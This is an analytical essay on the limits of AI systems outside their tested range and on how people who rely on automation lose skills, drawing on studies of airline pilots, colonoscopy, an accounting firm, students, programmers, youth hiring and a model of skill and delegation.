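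Questions about pictures remain difficult for AI models. *HumanSightBench* (2026) first tested eight models on 2,876 visual items, with three attempts at each. On 16% of the items, all eight models failed every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was added after this round.

Weather researchers can search their training data for similar storms, but the companies behind most leading language models do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot tell whether a failed question was out of distribution. Users cannot reliably judge a model's tested range by how hard a task is for people. An employer might reasonably assume, for example, that software able to solve advanced physics problems can also read a sign.

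### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system that could recognise unfamiliar conditions could stop or ask for help. Many systems report a confidence score, but the score may be highest where it is least reliable. A simple classifier that chooses between two classes adds up the evidence into a number s and reports a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−s). The size of s is proportional to the input's distance from the boundary between the classes. If the training example farthest from the boundary has an s of 2, its confidence is 88%. An input five times as far away on the same side has an s of 10 and a confidence of 99.995%, although the developers have no data that far out.

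Language models can state their confidence as a percentage. Calibration error measures the gap between that confidence and how often the models are right. It is zero if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. An encyclopaedia article on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reproduces results from February 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 46% of the time, with a calibration error of 50%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro was right 32% of the time, with an error of 49%. Those models are now several releases old, and some of the calibration error comes from mistakes in the answer key. An outside investigation suggested that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

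Another approach is to run several copies of a model and treat disagreement as a warning. This fails when the copies all make the same mistake. In the cyclone experiment, the five copies trained without strong storms produced 255 forecasts for Hurricane Lee from slightly different starting conditions. All 255 predicted that the storm would weaken at first, but it soon became a Category 5 hurricane.

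Engineers also build separate out-of-distribution detectors, which score how unusual an input is and raise an alarm above some threshold. Fang (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that in some settings no method can learn to do this reliably. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. If a new disease sometimes produces exactly the same scan as a known one, no detector can tell those scans apart. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) showed that detection is not always learnable even without overlap. The training data contain only familiar cases, which provide very little information for a detector that has to recognize every possible kind of novelty. Fang also found conditions under which detection can be learned, and these may hold in practice when engineers know roughly what novelty to expect.

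Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar cases are rare. If a share *u* of cases is unfamiliar, and the detector flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the familiar ones, then

share of alarms that are correct = *ud* / (*ud* + (1 − *u*)*f*)

Suppose 1% of cases are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of them and 5% of the familiar ones. Out of 10,000 cases, it flags 90 unfamiliar and 495 familiar ones, so about 15% of its alarms are correct. If only 0.1% of cases are unfamiliar, less than 2% of its alarms are correct. In the first example, the detector would have to flag no more than about 0.9% of familiar cases for at least half of its alarms to be correct.

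Whether this is acceptable depends on how much effort checking takes. If the first detector is paired with the system that is right on 99.5% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and it flags right and wrong answers at the same rate, its 585 alarms include about 47 wrong answers, or one for every twelve checks. A radiology department might be happy with that. A company whose staff already approve hundreds of requests a day probably would not get careful checks.

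Asking the same model again is cheaper but catches few errors. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested this on tasks in which models had to click on items in images. A second call to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 flagged 4 of the model's 23 errors, while a call to a model from a different company or family flagged 14. The numbers are small, but the second call caught so few because a model repeats most of its mistakes when it repeats the task. Seeing the result of an action does not reliably help either. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave leading models interactive visual puzzles. In the puzzles that let models watch the effect of each move, misread images still caused 48 of the 63 failures.

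### Loud and silent failures

A failure is loud if the system stops or produces obvious nonsense, and silent if it keeps producing plausible but wrong output. The British flight-planning software failed loudly by shutting down.

The version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms mostly failed with no sign of a problem in its output, forecasting a moderate hurricane in place of a devastating one. A few runs became unstable and broke down numerically, which a forecaster would have noticed. The hidden errors were more dangerous because a city might not evacuate.

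A natural defence is to check whether the forecast makes physical sense. In a real cyclone, the wind at a given distance from the centre nearly balances the pressure difference there. Sun and colleagues found that this balance failed near the centre in forecasts from both the version trained without strong storms and the full version, so an alarm based on it would have sounded for good forecasts as well as bad ones. A check can also miss bad forecasts. Chalumeau and colleagues found that in newer models, stronger winds go with lower pressure almost as closely as they do in the European centre's analyses, but the peak winds are still too weak. Those forecasts would pass a check on that relation while understating the danger.

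The surest way to check a system's output is against the actual outcome, so a silent failure can continue until someone learns that outcome. A forecaster can compare yesterday's forecast with this morning's pressure readings, but a hospital may not discover for years that its software passed a scan with an early tumour as clear.

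## How people lose skills that a machine has taken over

A radiologist who reads scans well unaided might catch a tumour that the software missed, but might no longer do so after years of relying on the software. Deskilling includes both losing a skill and never acquiring it. Researchers detect a loss by comparing people's current performance with their earlier performance. To detect a skill that people never acquired, researchers have to compare those people with others who learned without the machine.

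### What fades, and how quickly

Most of the evidence on forgetting comes from people who learned a task, stopped doing it completely and were tested later. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 1,344 such results from 457 reports, all on skills with a physical component. On tests of accuracy, people lost half of what they had gained from training after about 6.5 months without practice. On tests of speed, this took about 13 months. Someone returning to a task may therefore work at close to their old pace but make many more mistakes.

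Individual skills vary widely around these averages. In *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, one group of trainees cut their median time for a keyhole-surgery stitching task from 611 seconds to 196, then stopped practising. Six months later they took 309 seconds, keeping nearly three-quarters of the improvement. A second group kept practising at home and got slightly faster. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year. Emergency skills may not last as well. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, skill at managing a patient's airway or using a defibrillator declines within four to six months of training, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more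 than a year.

Mental skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Arthur, Bennett and colleagues found that performance after a break fell by 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and by 0.75 on physical ones. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person returning to a cognitive task would rank at about the 13th percentile of scores from the end of training, and one returning to a physical task at about the 23rd. Most of these results came from laboratories, where the tasks are often artificial.

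Even infrequent practice slows the loss. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, found that people who had occasional chances to perform a task kept more of their accuracy, and that people retained real-world tasks better than laboratory ones. Tatel also gave two reasons to be cautious about estimates of skill loss. Nearly half of the breaks in the pooled studies lasted a week or less, so estimates for a year rest on much less data. Many studies also averaged several attempts at the final test. Because people relearn during those attempts, the average understates how much they have forgotten at the first one, and an emergency may allow only one attempt.

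People who work alongside a machine have not completely stopped practising their skills. A pilot using an autopilot still sits in the cockpit and follows the flight, and airlines let pilots switch the automation off now and then. Human backup depends on whether supervising a machine maintains a skill as well as doing the work would.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested this with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each flew a simulator for about five hours around Memphis, an airport most of them did not know. The copilot, who worked for the experimenters, carried out routine tasks on request but, unlike a real colleague, never pointed out a problem or suggested a solution.

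The first set of tests covered hand skills, meaning reading the instruments and moving the controls. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director, a display that tells the pilot which way to steer, and then by hand without it. Only two of the 16 ever practised flying by hand without the flight director, but they all still flew reasonably well. On the approach to the airport area, they went off course in one of 48 assignments and missed seven of 48 speed targets and five of 48 height targets. The speed misses averaged 42 knots and the height misses 732 feet.

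In one phase of flight, pilots did worse with partial automation than with none. After an aborted landing, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets when they steered by hand while the computer controlled the throttle, and two when they controlled everything themselves. Casner and colleagues thought the fast pace of this phase tended to overwhelm the pilots' hand-flying skills, but that does not explain why they did better with less automation.

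The pilots did much worse at navigation. The experimenters took away the flight computer and its map, so the pilots had to find their way with radio beacons, which all of them had learned to use but none still practised with. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it. They made their errors in keeping track of the flight and deciding what to do next. Four pilots did not begin a descent that they had read from the chart and said aloud. Four did not set the final approach course, three went below the minimum safe height, and six flew the wrong heading after the aborted landing. One of the 16 pilots made no errors of this kind.

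The experimenters then made instruments fail and switched off the alerts that would normally have announced the failure.

| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Strayed from height or heading, or neared a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Wrong heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
| False airspeed on every display | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

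Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not then respond as needed. All five who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed reading was false, half the pilots set off the stall warning no more than twice before resolving the problem, and the other half set it off four to 13 times. Only five pilots added power after the first warning.

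An older experiment had similar results. In 1971 Mengelkoch and two colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand skills had hardly declined, but they were considerably worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position. Unlike that experiment, the 747 study had no earlier measurement of its pilots' skills. It shows which skills were weak in pilots who had spent most of their careers with automation, but we can only infer that automation weakened them. Some of these pilots may never have been good at diagnosing odd instrument readings, since three of the 16 did not report much early training in it.

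Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots' minds were elsewhere 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% when flying entirely by hand. Those whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggested that pilots keep their skill if they follow along while the computer navigates and lose it if they "set it and forget it". That is plausible, but with 16 pilots the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. Inattentive people might also navigate badly for reasons unrelated to automation.

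### Two studies of colonoscopy

Medicine has routine scores for individual professionals, which are rare in aviation. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Newer systems analyse the video as it plays and mark anything suspicious on the screen. Two research groups studied what happens to the detection rate when doctors who are used to this help work without it.

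Budzyń and colleagues published the first study in August 2025, using data from four Polish centres. Zhou (2025) summarises its design and results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues reported the second study, from a hospital in Yokohama, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*.

| | Poland | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies | 53, grouped by their earlier detection rates |
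| Places | Four centres | One hospital |
| Period | Three months before AI arrived and three months after | Three years |
| Examinations | 1,443, all without AI | 4,712, with and without AI |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Rose among strong detectors, no significant change among weaker ones |

The fall of 6 percentage points in the Polish study has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true change could have been small or very large. The fall also concerned the detection of ordinary adenomas, while the number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same. The doctors found six cancers before the AI arrived and eight after.

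To attribute the fall to AI, one would want to know

effect of AI = change among doctors who began using it − change among similar doctors who did not

The Polish study measured only the first of these two changes, and it could not separate that change from the effects of anything else that happened at the centres that winter. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have hurried or been tired. Zhou added that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

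The difference in sex between the two groups of patients does not explain the fall in the detection rate. The later group contained more men, and men in this study were more likely to have adenomas, so the difference should have raised the rate.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The study's figures support this doubt. The doctors did nearly half of the later examinations (648 of 1,382) without AI, and the research on forgetting gives no reason to expect a sharp decline in people who practise that often. A change of habit fits the timing better. Zhou cites laboratory work in which people's eyes moved less over the image when the software was marking it. Doctors who have begun to wait for the marks may keep waiting when they work without the software. Such a habit could presumably be reversed faster than forgetting,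 but patients examined before then would be no better off.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggested a more favourable interpretation: when a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They called this "skill reallocation" and thought it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to this and other letters that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that trials should establish whether the effect is real.

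The Japanese hospital installed AI in half its examination rooms, so its doctors also worked both with and without it. The team's short *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that detection without AI held steady or improved over the three years. If skill declined a little with each month of exposure, the decline should have been more obvious after three years than after three months. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors.

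"Robust" is too strong a word, because doctors tend to improve over three years anyway and no group at the hospital worked without AI throughout. Nobody can tell, then, whether the strong detectors would have improved more without it. The editorial itself noted that the study covered one hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors in the Japanese data had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. The rate of high-grade adenomas, the most dangerous kind, was 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it. They suggested that the software draws doctors' attention towards trivial growths and away from serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team said that the numbers were small, that the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across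 and so could easily be found without software, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching had not accounted for.

The percentages for high-grade adenomas are weaker evidence than they look. The counts were 79 and 72, much closer than the percentages, which suggests that the percentages are shares of all the growths found. Software that finds many extra small growths lowers that share even if doctors miss nothing serious. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, although if the two groups were the same size, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The team's preferred explanation is hidden differences between patients, but if these can double the number of cancers in one group, they could also conceal a decline in skill.

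The two studies do not prove that using AI makes doctors less skilled at colonoscopy. The Polish result justifies a randomised trial, but the Japanese result casts some doubt on the idea that doctors steadily lose their unaided skill even if they keep practising without AI. Neither group had used AI in every examination for years, and the concern about human backup is greatest for doctors who have.

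Even if the Polish figure is right, patients could still benefit overall. A review of 44 randomised trials, which Zhou cites, found adenoma detection rates of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without, a gain of 8 points. If doctors lose 6 points whenever the AI is unavailable, they would still find adenomas in more patients overall as long as they had it for more than about 43% of examinations. However, Budzyń and colleagues suspected that some doctors in the trials' unaided groups had already lost skill by using AI, which would exaggerate its benefit. If all of them had lost 6 points, the real gain would be only 2, and the AI would have to be available for more than about 75% of examinations. Most hospitals could meet either threshold, which explains why an employer might accept some deskilling. These calculations do not account for a week in which the software fails in every hospital at once.

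### An accounting firm that did not know what it had forgotten

A hospital can see skills decline by tracking its detection rate, but most office work has no comparable measure. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, where the loss of skill went unnoticed for years (*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, 2023).

The work was fixed-asset accounting, which tracks how buildings, vehicles and machines lose value. In the firm's country, the rules for company accounts differ from those for tax, and accountants must track the difference from year to year. In 2008 the firm bought rule-based software that did this and produced finished tax reports. It worked almost perfectly, and the accountants stopped checking its reports, although they were legally responsible for them. The software could explain its calculations, but the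 accountants rarely looked at the explanations. The firm made one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, and one accountant recalled paying little attention in those sessions.

After seven years, managers replaced the software with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's computing. They did not realise how much the old software had been doing. The employee who knew the rules best left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two kinds of depreciation, because the old software had always done this and some of the accountants had not known the step existed. The firm had to hire the old software's makers to correct the reports.

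The accountants then relearned the work from old files, manuals, workshops and outside courses, and their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017. Although there was no emergency and the firm had chosen when to switch the software off, it discovered the skill gap only when outsiders found the mistakes.

The researchers acknowledge that they arrived after the event and relied on interviews, and that only four of the people they interviewed had experienced the loss themselves. Nobody had tested the accountants before 2008. The case still shows both kinds of deskilling in one office. Sue, as the study calls her, had long experience of the work but lost her confidence in doing it. Amy and Mary joined at about the time the software arrived and never learned the finer points of the work because they had no need to. All three would have looked equally competent to a manager in 2015.

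In Rinta-Kahila's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI*, the accounting manager still considers such software highly beneficial. That view is reasonable because the firm had seven years of accurate reports with less work, although it then had to go through a difficult period of relearning.

### Learning with an AI assistant

Amy and Mary's position is becoming common as beginners in many jobs start out with AI tools. Researchers can study it more cleanly than forgetting, because in an experiment they can randomly assign who learns with the tool.

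In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied how practising with a chatbot affected nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In several mathematics lessons, some pupils practised with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, some with a version adapted for teaching, and some with only their books and notes. All of them then took an exam without help. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% better than the book group during practice but 17% worse in the exam, though they did not think they had learned less. Many of them had asked the chatbot for the answer.

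The adapted version gave hints instead of answers, and teachers had supplied it with the correct solutions and common mistakes for each problem. Pupils who used it scored 127% better during practice, but in the exam they did about as well as the book group. The adapted version had almost eliminated the harm, but it had not made pupils better at doing mathematics on their own.

Shen and Tamkin found a similar effect among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a 2026 study for the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete short tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that someone supervising an AI programmer needs most. The group with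 the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

How much people learned seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Those who had it write everything did badly in the quiz, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, scored about as well as people working alone. But the programmers chose how to use it, and the more curious ones might have learned more under any conditions. The school experiment is better evidence on this point because the version that gave hints went to pupils chosen at random.

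A medical example is consistent with the findings on hints. The Japanese colonoscopy team's reply cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues in which trainees who began with computer-aided detection went on to perform better colonoscopies. Software that marks a growth on the screen leaves the trainee to decide what it is, which may teach more than a finished answer. An employer could therefore help or hinder trainees' learning with the same underlying model, depending on whether the tool gives them answers or makes them work the answers out.

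All these experiments were short. The programmers' quiz came minutes after the task, and the pupils' exam came at the end of the lesson. They show that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it, but not whether someone who works this way for five years catches up later or falls further behind.

### Routine work and real emergencies

Human backup matters most when conditions fall outside the range in which the automation was tested. The research mostly measures whether people can do ordinary work without the tool, which is easier. The Polish doctors examined ordinary patients, and the pupils' exam problems were the same kind they had practised.

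The Polish study's measure also left out sessile serrated lesions, the growths for which unaided skill might matter most. These lesions can also become cancerous, but they look different from ordinary adenomas and are harder to spot. In a letter printed with that of van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov warned that doctors who wait for the software's marks may miss whatever it does not mark. Budzyń and his co-authors agreed that the loss of skill could be greater for serrated lesions.

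Research on emergency doctors has similar gaps. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found that about four-fifths of the studies it reviewed measured retention only to judge a teaching method. Most relied on simulators and checklists, and few included senior doctors, whom a hospital would call when its systems fail.

The false airspeed in the 747 simulator is the closest any of these studies came to a real emergency, because the pilots could not get the right answer from any instrument on board. The pilots also differed most from one another on this fault. Seven of the 16 had said that they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the rest on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues thought that the training might cover only a few familiar failures. An earlier simulator study by Casner and two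 co-authors supports this. Airline pilots handled stalls and other standard emergencies smoothly when these came in the form they knew from training, but much less reliably when the same emergencies surprised them.

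## Why organisations let human backup shrink, and whether it can be rebuilt

Employers decide how many people stay in practice, and they pay for it. Extra staff, training and time spent working without the machine cost money every year, while the benefit comes only when the automation fails. An employer that considers only its own accounts will keep a backup if

yearly cost < yearly chance of a failure × loss the backup would prevent × share of that loss the employer bears

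Suppose a backup team costs £1m a year, a failure happens once in ten years on average, and the team would prevent £30m of losses each time. That averages £3m a year, three times the team's cost. But if customers bear 80% of the loss, the employer saves only £0.6m a year and is better off without the team. Customers cannot easily correct this by choosing a more careful supplier, because they rarely know how many people a supplier could call on. In the 2023 NATS failure, airlines and passengers likewise bore most of the cost, although a large manual backup might not have been worth its price even to them.

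The savings from employing fewer people are also easier to see than the loss of skill. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, notes that labour is one of the most visible costs on a balance sheet, so a hiring freeze improves the figures quickly. The ability to diagnose a new kind of fault doesn't appear in the accounts, and managers who see software producing good work may conclude that they no longer need the people who understand it. The paper synthesises other people's research and does not measure how often managers make this mistake.

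Cutting human backup can also be the right decision if the automation has become so reliable that the team would hardly ever have anything to do. But an employer who bears only a small share of the loss from a failure would make the same cut whether or not it was the right decision.

### Who pays to train an expert

An employer can also hope to hire experts whom somebody else has trained. Suppose training a beginner costs £100,000 in pay and senior colleagues' time, and whoever employs the resulting expert gains £150,000 after paying them. If half of all trained staff leave, the employer that trained them can expect only £75,000 back per beginner. It may still train them because beginners do routine work while they learn. If that work is worth £60,000, the net cost of training is £40,000. Once software does the routine work, the net cost rises to £100,000 and the employer stops training,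 even though each new expert would still be worth £50,000 more than the training cost to employers as a whole.

Beginners can seldom borrow money to pay for their own training, as Ide (2025) explains in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. Much expertise is tacit, meaning that experts cannot fully write it down, so beginners have to learn it by working beside them. A lender cannot verify that a beginner has acquired such knowledge, and cannot repossess it if the beginner defaults. Beginners therefore exchange their labour for training, often by working long hours for low pay, and automation makes that labour less valuable. Ide also cites a study of a large American company, in which young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues later wrote better code and were more likely to leave for better jobs. Such departures give the employer less reason to train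 the next group.

### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

The best American evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Most of the difference came from employers hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do a task for them. In jobs where people use AI to help with a task, employment was flat or rising.

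Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the payroll data. But the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has kept growing since, long after interest rates peaked.

A study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC found a similar pattern. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. For young software developers and computer engineers, it fell by 42%. But Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the number of young people's permanent contracts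 ending in the most exposed jobs also fell, by 23%. Employers therefore had fewer people to replace, and the young people who stayed were gaining experience. The number of future experts has probably fallen much less than hiring has.

Canadian figures suggest the opposite. Statistics Canada compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3.0% in jobs where AI might replace people. Hiring in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations than in others,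 but its comparison starts in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI may explain only part of this.

How many beginners an occupation hires matters more for human backup than why it hires that number. An occupation that hires few people in their twenties today will have few experienced people in their thirties and forties later, whether the cause was AI, interest rates or a pandemic. Antonin Bergeaud, one of the economists behind the French study, warns in Clubic's *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* that when firms stop recruiting for several years, they also stop training, young people move to other fields, and a shortage follows. The cause does affect whether the shortage ends by itself. Firms that hired too many people in 2021 will eventually start hiring again, but firms whose software does the beginners' work may not.

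### When the best experts teach fewer people

Ide built an economic model of what happens over several generations. In this model, each expert runs one project made up of N tasks. Machines do I of them, so the expert hires N − I beginners, who all acquire that expert's level of skill and become the next generation of experts. The least skilled experts find no work. Average skill therefore rises, because the best people each teach more than one successor, and in the long run output grows in each generation by a factor of

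(N − I)^θ

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is larger when exceptional experts are more common.

In Ide's illustration, N is 2.7, I is 1 and θ is 0.5, so each expert teaches 1.7 beginners and output grows by about 30% per generation. Then machines take over another 0.5 of a task. Output immediately jumps to 68% above its old path, but each expert now teaches only 1.2 beginners and growth drops to about 10%. Output is 19% above the old path after two generations, level with it after three, and 16% below it after four.

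In this model, beginners keep their jobs, but the best experts need fewer of them, so more beginners learn from weaker experts and later pass on weaker skills. Youth employment statistics would not show this loss. However, the model's figures and the direction of the effect both depend on its assumptions. If automation lets the best experts run more projects, they may teach more people than before. Ide says there is little systematic evidence on where displaced beginners go, beyond anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that once struggled to attract them.

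### Software that no engineer fully understands

An organisation can keep all its engineers and still no longer understand a system that changes faster than they can study it. Some people in the industry call this *comprehension debt*. The Hindustan Times discussed it after an outage at Microsoft in late 2026 that disrupted email and other services for more than 14 hours. At one point Microsoft announced that it had fixed the problem, but users found that it had not. Executives at several technology companies told the newspaper that AI agents now write code faster than people can review it, so when something unexpected breaks, no engineer may understand enough of the system to diagnose it quickly.

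The outage is weak evidence for this. Microsoft has not linked it to AI-written code, and repairs to large systems often took hours before AI wrote any of their code. A comparison of how long engineers take to find faults in code written by agents and in code written by colleagues would be better evidence, but the executives offered none. In the closest experiment, by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who used an AI assistant did worse on a quiz about their work. It tested individuals on a short task, not a team that had run a large system for years.

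Rohde uses the broader term "capability debt" for cases where an organisation maintains its output by letting its skills and training run down. Part of his evidence is a 2025 trial by the research group METR, in which experienced developers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they were faster. The tools lacked knowledge about the projects that nobody had written down. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, and the trial measured speed rather than understanding.

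People also lose track of code that people wrote. NATS did not know that the 2021 rewrite of its flight-planning software had dropped an earlier check that would have caught the flight plan that stopped the system in 2023. AI could even reduce the problem, since an engineer can ask a model to explain unfamiliar code. During an outage, that works only if the model is available and its explanation is right. Comprehension debt is a plausible risk, but nobody has yet shown how large it is.

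### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to calculate when people lose a skill altogether. Their model has two equations, one for skill and one for how much work people hand to AI:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence. D is delegation, the share of tasks that people give to the AI, and D̄ is its average across the population. The left-hand sides are the rates at which H and D change over time, t. K is the AI's capability, with 1 as the level of a human expert. The other symbols are constants:

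| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | How fast people learn by practising |
| β | How fast they forget when they delegate |
| ε | How well someone with no skill can start learning, through education or training (0.01) |
| γ | How strongly people respond to a gap between the AI's capability and their own |
| δ | How strongly other people's delegation encourages them to delegate |

The first part of the skill equation is learning, which requires practice and so stops when people delegate everything (D = 1). Apart from a small contribution from ε, learning also requires some existing skill, and it slows as people approach full competence. The second part is forgetting, which grows with delegation. In the other equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. As they delegate, they forget, which widens the AI's advantage and leads them to delegate still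 more. The model's name comes from ecology, where enriching the food supply of a prey species can destabilise the populations of both predator and prey.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation. AI could do 70% of tasks and was unavailable in 5% of the steps.

| AI capability (K) | Human skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
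| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Human skill falls most steeply at an AI capability of about 0.85, which the paper calls the critical threshold. The threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model's constants. Outages reduced the loss of skill because they forced everyone to practise. At a capability of 0.9, skill ended at 0.127 if the AI never failed and at 0.346 if it was unavailable 25% of the time. Compulsory practice had a similar effect. Making people do a fifth of their work without AI raised skill from 0.159 to 0.305, but they had to do two-fifths without it for skill to pass 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient.

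The threshold's location probably depends on the simulated people's initial skill, which was about 0.8. An AI better than that gives them a reason to delegate from the first step. The tests of the threshold varied the constants but not the initial skill.

A capability of 0.85 is also hard to interpret in practice. Park and colleagues estimated capability by dividing AI scores on four professional and academic tests by human experts' scores, with a maximum of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. Newer models would presumably reach 1, at which point delegation in the equations can only rise, and every population ends up fully dependent. Park and colleagues describe their values as upper bounds because test scores may overstate how well AI does real work.

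### Whether the loss is permanent

The most alarming conclusion in *The enrichment paradox* is that once skill is close to zero, even removing the AI cannot restore it. The paper's own skill equation contradicts this. If the AI is gone, D is 0, the forgetting term disappears and the equation has an exact solution. The time that skill takes to rise from H₀ to H₁ is

ln[(H₁ + ε)(1 − H₀) / ((1 − H₁)(H₀ + ε))] / (α(1 + ε))

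With ε at 0.01, skill can recover even from 0, but much more slowly. It takes about 4.6/α to reach 0.5 from 0, compared with about 0.8/α from 0.3.

With the paper's usual learning rate of 0.05, these times are 92 and 17 steps. Park and colleagues give about 2,000 steps for the climb from zero. That number is 1/(αε), which assumes that people keep learning at their very slow initial rate. In the equation, however, they learn faster as their skill grows. A test of different values of ε in the same paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 steps, which matches the exact solution for a starting skill of 0.01.

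The paper also states that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. But at the paper's usual rates, with β at 0.03, full delegation takes about 146 steps to reduce skill from 0.8 to 0.01, and practice without AI takes about 105 steps to restore it. If the decline took ten years, the recovery would take about seven.

The delegation equation creates the trap in the model. While the AI works and outperforms them, people with little skill have no reason to practise, so they stay dependent. The social-pressure term keeps full dependence stable even if the AI's capability drops to zero, which would mean people keep giving work to a machine that can't do any of it. A real withdrawal would force them to stop, as the paper's simulated outages do. The realistic danger is that people stay dependent while their AI works and then have to relearn during the emergency,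 when even the shorter of these recovery times could be far too long.

Recovery takes longer when ε, which represents teaching resources such as courses, manuals and apprenticeships, is smaller. But reducing ε a hundredfold, to 0.0001, only doubles the time skill takes to rise from 0 to 0.5. If ε is exactly zero, a population with no skill never recovers. For ε to be zero, there would have to be nobody who can teach the skill, no usable records and nobody who can work it out again, which is a much stronger condition than a few decades of disuse. Park and colleagues sensibly recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

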